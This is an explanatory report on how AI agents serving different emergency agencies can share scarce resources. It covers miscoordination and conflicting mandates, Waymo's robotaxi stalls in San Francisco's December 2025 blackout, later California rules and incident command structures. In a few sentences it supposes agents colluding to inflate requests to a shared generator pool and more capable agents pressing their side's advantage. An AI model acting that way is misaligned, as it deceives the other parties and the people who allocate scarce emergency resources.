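# Coordinating AI agents that serve different organizations with conflicting mandates in a crisis

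## What the problem is, and an example to work with

Several public agencies usually respond to a large emergency, each with its own duties. A fire service, a police force, a transit operator and an electricity utility may all need the same road or generator within the same ten minutes, and generally none can give the others orders. If each agency hands part of its response to an AI system, those systems have to share scarce resources quickly on behalf of organizations that want different outcomes.

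In this report, an *agent* is an AI system that plans, acts through tools or machines, observes the result and repeats, on someone's behalf. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) do not count a system without that loop as an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Software that only transcribes an emergency call is therefore not an agent, but it would be if it also read the transcript, sent a fire engine, checked whether the engine arrived and sent another if it didn't.

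An agent's *principal* is the organization it acts for and answers to. The principal's *mandate* is what it has to achieve and the legal duties and limits that bind it. A *shared resource* is anything several principals need that cannot serve them all at once, such as a road, a repair crew or the current in a power line. A *crisis* is a period when demand for shared resources exceeds supply, the facts change faster than anyone can confirm them, and people may die if a decision comes late.

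### No one to settle it by order

If two agents of the same fire department disagree about where to send an engine, the duty chief settles it. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposal for how agents of different owners should exchange plans and disputes, lists three things that change once the agents have separate principals.

First, there is no longer a duty chief, so no person or program has authority over all the agents. A dispute can therefore end in only three ways: the principals agree, they apply a policy, or they turn to an arbiter. They need to agree on the policy or arbiter before the emergency starts.

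Agents also have less reason to trust each other when they serve different organizations. Agents inside one organization can assume that the others follow the same policies. An agent from another organization may have different goals and a different tolerance for risk, a reason to misreport, or a bug, and these are hard to tell apart from outside.

The records are also split between the organizations. After a fire, the utility has a log of when it opened a switch, and the fire service has a log of when it asked the utility to do so. Unless the two arranged it earlier, nobody has a record that joins the request to the action and states what each side knew at the time. Qian and colleagues want each principal to be able to verify all of these details independently. Their own examples, engineers editing the same code and a family planning a trip, have low stakes. An emergency has the same structure,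 but a city can't undo a wrong decision the way a programmer can undo an edit.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents' owners share. Under *singular* governance, one organization controls every agent. Under *federated* governance, several organizations deploy agents into a shared setting with agreed rules. In an *open* environment, no central authority governs. City agencies are federated if they have agreed on rules for their agents. If they haven't, they are probably closer to an open environment than they realize. Human responders use a federated arrangement called unified command, in which agencies share command of an incident while each keeps its legal authority.

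### A substation fire

In this invented example, a substation fire blacks out a third of a city on a winter evening. Traffic signals go dark across several districts, and some underground lines lose power. This opening resembles the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Fire, police, transit and the utility each run an agent that can read its own agency's data, message the other three, and direct some equipment and crews.

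| Principal | Mandate |
|---|---|
| Fire service | Rescue people and put out the fire without exposing crews to needless danger. |
| Police force | Protect the public, keep order and keep emergency routes passable. |
| Transit operator | Bring every passenger to safety and keep running whatever service is safe to run. |
| Electricity utility | Restore power to as many customers as possible, as soon as it can do so safely. |

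The agencies compete for three things.

A regional pool, which none of the four organizations controls, has two mobile generators available, and each organization makes a reasonable request for one. The fire service wants it for the pumping station that feeds its hydrants, the police for a radio site whose batteries are running down, and transit for an underground station that has lost its lights and fans. The utility wants one for the control room of a neighboring substation, because without that control room it can restore power only slowly.

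One wide road leads to the affected district, and the alternative is a detour through side streets. Fire engines, buses for stranded passengers, repair trucks and police vehicles all have reason to use the wide road.

The last is a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation out to a district. It runs past the burning building and is still live because another substation supplies it. The fire service wants it switched off before crews bring water near it. Transit needs it on because it powers the trains that are bringing passengers out of a tunnel. The utility owns the switch and has its own reasons to keep customers connected.

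### Miscoordination and conflict of mandates

Some of the trouble in this city comes from agencies failing to coordinate their actions, and some from agencies needing incompatible things. These problems need different remedies, but they can look identical from outside, since either can end with a fire engine and a bus blocking each other.

This example covers only the road, and only the fire and transit agents. Each sends a convoy by the corridor or by the detour. If both choose the same route, they jam it and each scores 0. If they choose different routes, the agency on the corridor scores 3 and the agency on the detour scores *d*, which depends on how good the detour is. In each cell below, the fire service's score comes first.

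| | Transit takes the corridor | Transit takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| **Fire takes the corridor** | 0, 0 | 3, *d* |
| **Fire takes the detour** | *d*, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that the detour is as good as the corridor, so that *d* = 3. Neither agency cares which route it gets, as long as the other takes a different one. If the agents cannot communicate and each picks at random, they choose the same route half the time. This is *miscoordination*, a failure among agents whose aims are compatible but whose actions do not fit together. The fire agent can prevent it with one message saying that it will take the corridor, and the transit agent then takes the detour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the parties want the same outcome, the sender has no incentive to lie and the receiver has no incentive to ignore the message.

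The cure works only if the agents realize there is something to coordinate and mean the same thing by their messages. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When put on the same road, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models (versions of GPT-3.5) are weak by present standards, but the failures came from their mismatched rules, not from that weakness.

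Now suppose the detour is slow, so that *d* = 1. The fire service prefers the top right cell, at 3 against 1, and transit prefers the bottom left for the same reason. Each would rather the other gave way, but would give way itself rather than jam the road. This is a *conflict of mandates*, in which serving one mandate better means serving the other worse. A perfect radio link and complete knowledge of the table would not settle the disagreement, since each agent can announce that it is taking the corridor.

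Both agencies do worse without a rule. If their agents are equally stubborn, the game has one balance point, where each goes for the corridor three times in four and neither can gain by changing its odds. They then meet in the corridor 9 times in 16, and once in 16 they both give way and jam the detour. Each scores 0.75 on average, less than the 1 an agency gets by yielding while the other takes the corridor. If they had agreed beforehand to follow a coin toss, each would average 2. In practice, a sensible rule would depend on which convoy is more urgent, but even a coin toss beats no rule here. The improvement comes from the agencies' prior commitment to follow the rule, and more talk about who needs the road would not have produced it.

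Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They use "conflict" for any outcome, among parties with partly different goals, in which at least one party could have done better without any other doing worse. This differs slightly from the conflict of mandates described above. The jam on the corridor fits their definition. Giving the fire service the corridor and transit the detour does not, however long the passengers wait, because transit could not do better without the fire service doing worse. So agents can avoid every conflict of this kind without settling who bears the loss. Collusion is cooperation that the people affected do not want, as when pricing programs keep prices high. It plays a smaller part in an emergency, though two agencies whose agents agreed to inflate their requests to the generator pool would come close to it.

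Better AI will probably take care of miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expect to shrink as systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They are less hopeful about conflict, which may get worse because a more capable agent is also better at pressing its own side's advantage. Making each agent more faithful to its principal doesn't help either. A perfectly faithful transit agent will hold out for the live feeder for as long as a train is in the tunnel, and it would be failing the transit operator if it didn't. But capable agents could also search through more possible compromises than a tired official can, monitor whether the parties keep an agreement, or mediate. If the last train is four minutes from the platform and the crews can spend those minutes on the far side of the building, fire and transit could make a deal that requires little sacrifice from either,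 provided someone finds it in time.

### What time pressure, uncertainty and broken links add

Having only four minutes causes two problems. First, the agents may not have time to resolve miscoordination by communicating. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents that could otherwise have talked through a problem can still fail when decisions must be made in a split second or communication takes too many resources. Agents built by different suppliers for different agencies may also have no history of working together to rely on. Second, when mandates conflict, delay favors one side. The line stays live while the agents argue about the feeder, so transit gets what it asked for and the fire crews wait.

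The distinction in the table is less clear in practice because the agencies aren't given the value of *d*. The fire agent may have a report of a fallen pole on the detour, while the transit agent's map shows a clear street. The transit agency then believes it only needs to settle who goes which way, while the fire service believes it faces a real sacrifice. Sharing the report would help. Sharing helps less with things only one side can know, such as how badly the police need their radio site, because the other agencies can't quickly check the claim.

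Then the links fail. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a market survey by the research organization RAND, found that about 78 percent of AI products relevant to emergency management stop working without a continuous connection. Another 11 percent tolerate short interruptions, and only 10 percent work fully offline. Even a local network that survives the blackout may not be enough, since most of these products also depend on the supplier's servers.

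An agent therefore needs a *default action* to take when no decision or message arrives in time. The agents' defaults have to be compatible. If the fire agent and the transit agent are each set to take the corridor when the link drops, the corridor will jam while neither can warn the other, even though each setting is sensible on its own. Agencies can prevent this with a coordination protocol, an agreed set of messages and rules, but only if they write it before the crisis.

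### How far agencies had got by late 2026

The AI agents that emergency agencies run mostly answer the telephone. Police in Colorado Springs put one on non-emergency calls in September 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*). The Salt Lake Valley's emergency communications center scheduled a similar assistant for December 4, with trained dispatchers still taking 911 calls (KSL, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*). New Orleans uses AI closer to emergency response, to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is free (TechSpot, 2026, *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers*).

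Other tools assist people, who still make the decision. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, for example, software monitors live calls for keywords and alerts a supervisor, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's guide to AI in emergency communications centers (CISA, 2025).

It is hard to say how common any of this is. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey*, for the trade outlet FireRescue1, that 42 percent of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centers that have only begun to consider AI, so the share using it daily could be far lower.

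Emergency management offices plan for disasters and organize the response across agencies. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which only 23 percent of local offices and 58 percent of state offices had access to any kind of AI. Those numbers are more than a year old and have probably risen. Utilities appear to be further along, but they use AI mainly for administration and communication rather than for controlling equipment such as switches.

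Few AI products on the market help organizations coordinate with each other. Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies and judged coordination across organizations to be "weakly automated". For example, they found only one product that helped organizations that manage volunteers and donations coordinate with each other. Their count comes almost entirely from public information about what companies sell, so it could miss systems that a utility or transit operator built for itself.

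Most of what the substation scenario calls for has only been proposed. *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026), a Newsweek article, describes a platform in development that would give agencies, companies and residents a common operating picture (a shared, current account of the incident and the available resources) and use AI to match requests for help with resources. Of these projects, it comes closest to addressing the question of the two generators. But matching is the easier half of that question, because four requests are good matches for the city's two generators and the harder half is choosing among them. In the same article, Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers, cautioned that vendors' demonstrations often use controlled scenarios and clean data, which may not reflect a real emergency.

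## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

During the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, one company's AI agents, Waymo's driverless taxis, got in the way of several public agencies that had no authority over them. The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission regulate such cars, and the city has little say over them. The city relied on human 911 dispatchers, fire crews and bus drivers, so the case can't show how two agencies' AI agents would treat each other. However, both Waymo and the city left detailed accounts of what happened.

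### From a substation fire to a backlog

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published within days, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is safe. The assistant is a person elsewhere who can respond or give the car a new task, but who doesn't steer it. Waymo added these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages.

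During the blackout, the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. They sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them, so cars stood in the road waiting.

Most of the figures for what followed come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). SFMTA, which runs the city's streets and buses, filed the document with the Public Utilities Commission on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency management departments. It repeats three figures that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area, and they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, about twice per car. In 96 percent of those cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to fetch it.

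That leaves as many as 64 stops in which somebody had to retrieve the car by hand. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, put the number at 63 or more in its summary of a city hearing on March 2, 2026. In the same summary, SFCTA wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, and some news reports repeated that figure, but it is almost certainly the number of stops, not cars.

If every long stop happened at a dark signal, there was about one long stop for every four or five signals the robotaxis crossed. Nobody outside Waymo and the commission can check that assumption, because Waymo has not published the locations of the stops.

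Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. It told the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves.

### Stopped cars and emergency crews

Dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation fire at 2:18 p.m. The first crew arrived two minutes later and met the first obstruction, a Waymo car blocking traffic. The crew had to move the car so that other fire engines could get in.

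In the early evening, two emergencies in different parts of the city depended on the same Waymo telephone line for first responders. SFMTA's filing gives the times.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out toward Natoma and 7th streets. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 | City staff call the hotline and ask Waymo to move the car. |
| 5:32 | Dispatchers send crews to a building fire near Grant Avenue. The city messages robotaxi companies to avoid the area. |
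| 5:36 | The first fire crew arrives. |
| 5:37 | The city sends a second message to avoid the area. |
| 5:43 | Another crew cannot get through because a Waymo car fully blocks Grant Avenue. Dispatchers call the hotline. |
| 5:53 | The dispatcher calling about Grant Avenue is still on hold. |
| 5:55 | Staff call again about the ambulance, to ask when a Waymo field team will arrive. |

The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The filing does not give the patient's condition or outcome, so the harm from the delay is unknown.

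The messages about Grant Avenue used a method that the city and Waymo had tried before. Waymo had built a system that lets the fire department mark off the area around a fire so that Waymo cars avoid it, and a fire chief interviewed for Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off* thought it worked pretty well. The method did not keep Grant Avenue clear on December 20. The city's records don't show whether the car entered after the first message or was already there and unable to move, which would be a different fault.

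Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher waited through most of a 53-minute call. They had little time to spare because 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the great majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo himself. He had also stepped in on June 8, 2025, when five hotline calls totaling 38 minutes got no effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after he sent a text message.

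SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo car was blocking a bus or other transit vehicle, and one of the blocked vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The true totals are probably higher, because the agency's staff were busy running the service and reported many incidents only by word of mouth.

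### Where the two accounts differ

Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals, and wrote that its own delays contributed to congestion "in some cases". The city agencies don't really dispute this. They concede that they can't separate the effect of the stranded cars from that of the blackout, and that their records aren't designed to, so nobody can say how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. The three fire department incidents are firmer evidence, because the department's records identify a Waymo car in the way in each one.

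The accounts conflict over the effect of suspending service. Waymo wrote that pausing and parking the fleet kept its cars from adding to congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery. But the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the pause began. Some people may have reported a stopped car long after it stopped, which would make the evening look worse than it was, but dispatchers were still calling the hotline until about 8 p.m. The pause seems to have ended new trips without quickly clearing the cars that were already stuck.

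Waymo's December account also leaves out the hotline that first responders used to get stranded cars moved. At the March hearing, the company apologized and said the surge in requests from the cars, which had left them stranded, had also slowed its answers to first responders. An agency that relies on a hotline as its backup should ask whether it would still work during the failure it is meant for.

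At the same hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet size, or when it would have more capacity. It had given the Public Utilities Commission details of each stoppage but claimed confidentiality, so the city could not see them. Qian and colleagues' concern about records split between organizations applies here, because no public record combines the city's information on when it called with Waymo's information on what the car was doing.

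Most of the problem was miscoordination, since Waymo gains nothing by holding up an ambulance. But Waymo's and the city's mandates also conflicted in some ways. Waymo would have to pay for spare remote assistants every day, though much of their benefit in a blackout goes to fire crews and bus passengers. The company also has commercial reasons to keep its stoppage data private, while the city needs that data to plan for the next emergency. Better communication between the cars and the dispatchers would not resolve either conflict.

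### California's rules from July 2026

California had passed a law on this problem before the blackout, but its emergency provisions were not yet in force. The governor signed California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) in September 2024, and manufacturers had to comply with the DMV's emergency-response rules from July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). In December 2025 the city could ask that Waymo's cars avoid a street, but it could not yet rely on these rules.

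The rules require a company to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and have a person answer within 30 seconds. That person must know the status of the company's cars on the road and be able to stop a car, release it to a responder, or move it as the responder directs.

They also let emergency officials order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area by sending an *emergency geofencing message*, which specifies the location and an initial duration. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. Violations can lead to permit restrictions or a suspension, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Police officers can also issue a notice of noncompliance, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

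The statute's two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, which may take longer to leave. A company has 30 business days to set up the message channel after an official gives notice of wanting to use it. An "emergency" must be a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action.

If the rules had applied in December, a 53-minute wait would clearly have violated them. They might have helped less on Grant Avenue. A message at 5:32 would have required Waymo to instruct its fleet by 5:34, but a car waiting for a remote assistant's answer could have received the instruction and stayed where it was.

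### The Fourth of July gridlock

The rules had been in force for three days when San Francisco launched its Fourth of July fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 100,000 people crowded into the northern waterfront, which has no rail line, according to Streetsblog SF's *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit* (2026). As they tried to leave, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge. Some sat in traffic so long that they had to be towed.

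KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymo cars blocked the show's only parking area for hours. Waymo declined to say how many cars had trouble.

Many people there also lost cell service. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). He estimated that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at the same time even when communications work.

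The geofencing rule obliges a company to act only after an official sends a message, so the gridlock on July 4 may not mean that the rule failed its first test. Live in the Future (2026), a commentary site, states that nobody sent a message that night because the system was new and untested. This is weak evidence, because the claim has no official confirmation and the explanation is hard to reconcile with San Francisco having sent "avoid the area" messages for at least a year. Until the city or Waymo clarifies whether a message was sent, July 4 provides evidence about gridlock but little about whether companies obey the rule.

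An official might have had innocent reasons for not sending a message. If the city first gave formal notice on July 1, Waymo had until mid-August to finish setting up the channel. A scheduled fireworks show also may not count as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", although a blocked evacuation route or an injured spectator could.

Streetsblog SF blamed the jam mostly on the fireworks drawing more people than the area's transport could carry. The city's transit system had 41,000 more boardings than on the previous Fourth of July, and some trips took two or three times as long as usual. This fairly explains why there was a jam, but it doesn't excuse the driverless cars' part in making it worse. Lurie later wrote that immobilized driverless cars had blocked key streets and that shuttle buses were trapped in the gridlock.

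### The federal bill and SB 1246

Lurie, who could do little more than appeal to the state, made that complaint in a letter to California's transportation secretary a few weeks after the fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that he asked the state to require companies to show that they can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying their cars.

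On July 28 he joined Congressman Kevin Mullin at a San Francisco fire station to announce the proposed federal AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would make companies accountable for their hotlines and for training first responders, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Pho (2026) noted in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that the standards would keep robotaxis out of responders' way only "on paper". A federal law appeals to a city because the same duties would apply wherever a company operates.

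California moved faster. The governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on September 30, 2026, but its provisions don't take effect until July 1, 2028, according to the bill's digest (CalMatters' *SB 1246*, 2026) and full text (GovBuddy's *SB 1246*, 2026). Several of the duties it imposes correspond to problems in December 2025.

| Problem in December 2025 | Duty from July 2028 |
|---|---|
| Requests from the cars outran the staff. | Companies must have enough communications capacity and staff to respond immediately, unless an outside telecommunications failure cuts off the car. |
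| A car blocked a fire crew after two messages to avoid the area. | Companies must acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes. |
| Firefighters had to move cars themselves. | Companies must immediately send a technician who can move or tow the car when an emergency official asks for one. |
| City agencies had no map of the stalled cars. | In a fleetwide failure, companies must immediately tell local dispatchers where the affected cars are and what state they are in. |
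| The city could not see the stoppage data. | Companies must report to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each company. |

The most important of these is the staffing duty, which requires a company to have enough communications capacity for the greatest number of simultaneous sessions that its own design, hazard analysis and planning identify. If its planners don't anticipate a blackout across a third of the city, that number will be too low. SFMTA had asked the commission for broader requirements, including emergency plans that grow with the fleet, consultation with local agencies on those plans, and joint exercises to test them, but SB 1246 doesn't require the exercises.

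Its fines are also narrow. A city attorney can sue for up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician or report a fleetwide failure as required. The larger penalty, up to $10,000 per car, applies when a commercial driverless car obstructs or interferes with an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

That starting point could matter a great deal. In the ambulance case, the city logged the first hotline call 27 minutes before the call asking when the field team would arrive, so those two entries alone would not prove that the limit had passed. In the Grant Avenue case, the dispatcher was on hold, and a company could argue that someone on hold hasn't yet asked for anything. Slow answers would still violate the 30-second rule, but the new civil fines do not cover that rule, so enforcing it falls mainly to the DMV through its power over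 permits. A court setting a fine may also consider circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control, and a citywide blackout is an obvious example for a company to cite.

### Safe stops and orders that cars can follow

Stopping when the software is unsure is a sensible default for a single car on an ordinary day, but hundreds of Waymo's cars run the same software, so a blackout can make many of them stop at once. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, has described lines of cars in which "the rest turn into paperweights" when the first one can't work out what to do. Waymo's general safety record is good, and Axios reported research that credited its cars with 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco.

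To catch this problem, designers have to test where a car stops, who needs that piece of road, and how many other cars will be stopping at the same moment, as well as whether the stop protects the passengers and the nearest pedestrians. Waymo gave its fleet a better instruction at 5:55 p.m., when it told the cars to pull over and park. A car could do something similar by default, leaving the traffic lane while it still can if it gets no answer within a set time.

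Orders from outside the company also have practical limits. When a Waymo car is in the way, San Francisco firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. A company representative may then try to move the car remotely, and if that fails too, the company can hand over control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Every step after the hand signals needs someone at the company to respond. For cars built without a steering wheel or pedals, SB 1246 requires as a fallback that remote staff be able to put the car in neutral so that responders can move it, but this also depends on a working connection.

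A legal power to command a fleet is of little use unless the communication channel works under load and the cars are physically able to carry out the order. On December 20, the telephone line was the weak point. On July 4, even a prompt order to leave the Presidio would have reached cars surrounded by full streets, and some cars would not have received it at all.

For Fleet Week in October 2026, the city changed its timing and barred Waymo and its competitor Zoox in advance from a large part of the waterfront area, including the entire Presidio. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* (2026) reported the restrictions. According to Barmann's *Tuesday Morning Topline* (2026), the boundaries included a ban on pickups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf. An SFMTA official attributed the decision to lessons from July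 4. The city also added transit service and discouraged people from driving, so even a smooth weekend could not have shown how much the geofence contributed. Officials can issue an order like this while the cars can still follow it because the event is planned, which isn't possible with a substation fire.

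## How agencies share command, and how well it works

American emergency agencies that cannot command one another work together through the *Incident Command System* (ICS), a standard hierarchy and set of procedures that responders set up for one emergency and dissolve afterwards. Any AI agents that the agencies deploy will have to fit into ICS, because the officials supervising the agents will be working within it. British emergency services use a looser method. Both methods have been used in real emergencies for years, but researchers know less than one might expect about how well they work.

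### From California wildfires to a national standard

ICS grew out of a series of destructive California wildfires that began with the Laguna fire of 1970. Studies of the response traced most of the problems to poor communication and management, and fewer to bad tactics or a shortage of engines. Departments used conflicting radio codes and terms. Crews were often unsure who supervised them, and some acted without direction from whoever was in charge, which firefighters call "freelancing".

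Planners first focused on how departments should share engines among several fires. FIRESCOPE, a partnership of fire agencies formed in Southern California in 1972, recognized that the crews at a single fire also needed a common structure, and developed the Incident Command System (ICS) over the next decade.

The federal government made ICS a national standard in 2004, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by building it into the National Incident Management System (NIMS). From the 2005 fiscal year, federal departments had to make NIMS a condition of their preparedness grants, according to the National Response Team's *Unified Command Technical Assistance Document* (2007). Federal departments must also use it themselves, according to the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026).

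### The working parts of ICS

The first crew to arrive establishes command, and its senior member becomes the *incident commander*. A small incident, such as a dumpster fire, may need no other named role. As an incident grows, the commander hands off work to four sections (operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration) and may also hand command to someone more senior. When the incident shrinks, the roles merge again.

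Each person in the structure reports to only one supervisor, so that nobody receives conflicting orders. Each supervisor directs three to seven people or units, ideally five. This range is called the *span of control*, and a supervisor who exceeds it has to split the group and appoint someone to lead the new part.

ICS also gives everyone the same vocabulary. A fire engine or generator is "assigned" if it is working under a supervisor, "available" if it is ready but has no assignment, and "out of service" otherwise. FIRESCOPE's *ICS 420-1.3* (2020), a guide to managing several incidents at once, defines a "staging area" as a place for resources that can deploy within three minutes and a "mobilization center" as a place for those still waiting for an assignment.

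Responders coordinate through the *incident action plan*, which must cover what they want to do, who is responsible for doing it, how they will communicate, and what happens if someone is hurt. Each plan covers one *operational period*, usually 12 hours. The commander sets objectives for the period, the operations chief works out how to meet them and with what resources, and the planning section compiles the plan. Once the commander approves it, supervisors brief their crews. Staff track progress while the crews work, and start on the next plan before the period ends.

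In the substation fire, one objective might be to bring all passengers out of the tunnel by 6:40 p.m. and switch off the feeder by 6:45. The plan would name the transit supervisor responsible for the evacuation and the utility operator responsible for the feeder. But the dispute over the feeder starts within minutes, long before anyone has written a plan for a 12-hour period. Early on, the plan is whatever the first commander says over the radio, and the agents would have to work from that or from rules their principals had already agreed on.

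### Unified command, step by step

A single commander makes sense when one agency is clearly responsible. According to a training lesson from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), the developers of ICS recognized early on that many incidents cross the boundaries of one agency's territory or duties, so a single commander from one agency didn't suit them. Their solution was *unified command*, which has no single commander, according to *Unified Command* by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The members manage the incident through jointly approved objectives, and each agency remains accountable for its own actions.

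The National Response Team, a body of 16 federal agencies that plans for oil and chemical spills, gives the fullest account of how agencies share command. To be considered for a seat in the command group, an organization should have a legal responsibility for the incident, an area of responsibility that the incident affects, regulatory authority over a major part of the response, and resources to contribute. Its representative should be able to commit its equipment and money immediately, and it should keep someone with that power available at all hours. The team also advises keeping the group as small as possible.

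The fire service and the police would get seats in the command at the substation fire. The utility might not, especially if it is a private company with no legal authority over fires. Organizations without jurisdiction usually send a representative to the command's liaison officer or place staff in one of the sections. In that case, the only organization able to switch off the feeder would not be part of the group deciding whether to do so.

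Some agencies that are entitled to share command don't do so. When a wildfire burns from a national forest into a city, both the federal government and the city's fire chief have clear responsibilities. But *Unified Command at Wildfires*, an article in Fire Engineering, describes local jurisdictions across the country letting others relegate them to the role of agency representative. A city in that role can still argue for what it needs, but it no longer approves the objectives.

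The members begin with a short meeting, which the National Response Team divides into five steps.

1. They discuss their priorities. Safety of human life comes first for all of them, but each agency also has priorities of its own.
2. Each member explains what its organization can contribute and what limits it, including political limits.
3. They agree on one set of objectives for the whole incident, specific enough to measure and with a time attached.
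4. They adopt a strategy, or ask their staff for several and approve one later.
5. They choose a spokesperson. The members can argue in private, but outside the meeting they speak with one voice.

The planning section then writes a single plan. One operations chief, normally from the agency with the greatest jurisdictional involvement, directs every agency's crews under that plan, so the agencies share authority only at the top. A police officer closing a road and a firefighter driving down it follow the same plan and report, through their supervisors, to the same chief.

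The National Response Team expects members to resolve most disagreements by understanding the reasons behind them. When they can't, they normally defer to the member whose agency has primary jurisdiction over the issue. In a spill, they can also refer the matter to a regional team of agencies for further discussion.

This rule works well if everyone agrees on what the issue is. In the feeder case, the fire service could call it a question of crew safety at a fire, transit could call it one of evacuating passengers, and the utility could call it one of operating the grid. Each description gives a different agency the last word. To avoid this argument during the fire, the agencies could list beforehand the decisions most likely to divide them and name who makes each one, in a form that software can apply. Wisconsin's natural resources department took a step in this direction by signing an agreement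 with the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the Coast Guard. It acknowledges each side's authority over spills and calls for defining everyone's role well before an incident.

### Deepwater Horizon and the company inside the command

Unified command can include a private company, even the one that caused the emergency. For an oil or chemical spill, the National Response Team lists four usual members: a federal coordinator, a state coordinator, the commander of the local emergency response and the incident commander of the company that may be liable.

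The largest test of this arrangement began on April 20, 2010, when an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. BP worked inside the unified command with the Coast Guard and other agencies. When reporters asked Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral leading the federal response, about pushing BP aside, he asked what the government would replace it with. BP was included largely because the government had neither the equipment nor the engineers to close a well about 1,500 meters under water.

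BP also had a reason to understate the size of the leak, because its federal fines would depend on how many barrels escaped. For weeks, officials used an estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists later put the initial flow at about 62,000. The low figure came from a government scientist, so BP's presence in the command doesn't explain the whole error. However, BP had much higher internal estimates, and it later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by misrepresenting the flow. The presidential commission that investigated the spill thought the low official figures might have hindered attempts to stop the leak.

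The second step of the first meeting depends on members honestly stating their capabilities and limits. The National Response Team calls this an obligation, but it also recognizes that members may care about business survival, their public image and possible criminal prosecution. Its main safeguard is that the federal coordinator keeps the authority to direct the response to a spill, even if other members disagree. This authority helps when the company refuses to do something, but it doesn't help much when only the company has the data. The coordinator then needs someone independent to take the measurements.

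Keeping companies out of the command also has drawbacks. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo was outside the command, and dispatchers had to rely on its hotline. A Waymo employee at the command post with authority to redirect the fleet would have given the city a second way to reach the company, though cars waiting for remote assistance might still not have moved.

### Ranking incidents that compete for resources

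A unified command manages one incident. When several incidents need the same aircraft or generators, agencies can set up a *multi-agency coordination group*, or MAC group. Its members are typically senior executives of agencies that the emergency affects and that have committed resources to it, according to FEMA's *MAC Group Definition and Composition*. Businesses and volunteer organizations can also be members. The group sets policy and decides who gets scarce resources, but it doesn't command anyone at the scene.

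An *area command* has operational authority over the incidents assigned to it, typically between two and seven, so it can take a crew from one incident and send it to another. It is easy to confuse with a MAC group, which deals with the agencies rather than the incident commanders and mostly reassigns resources as incidents release them.

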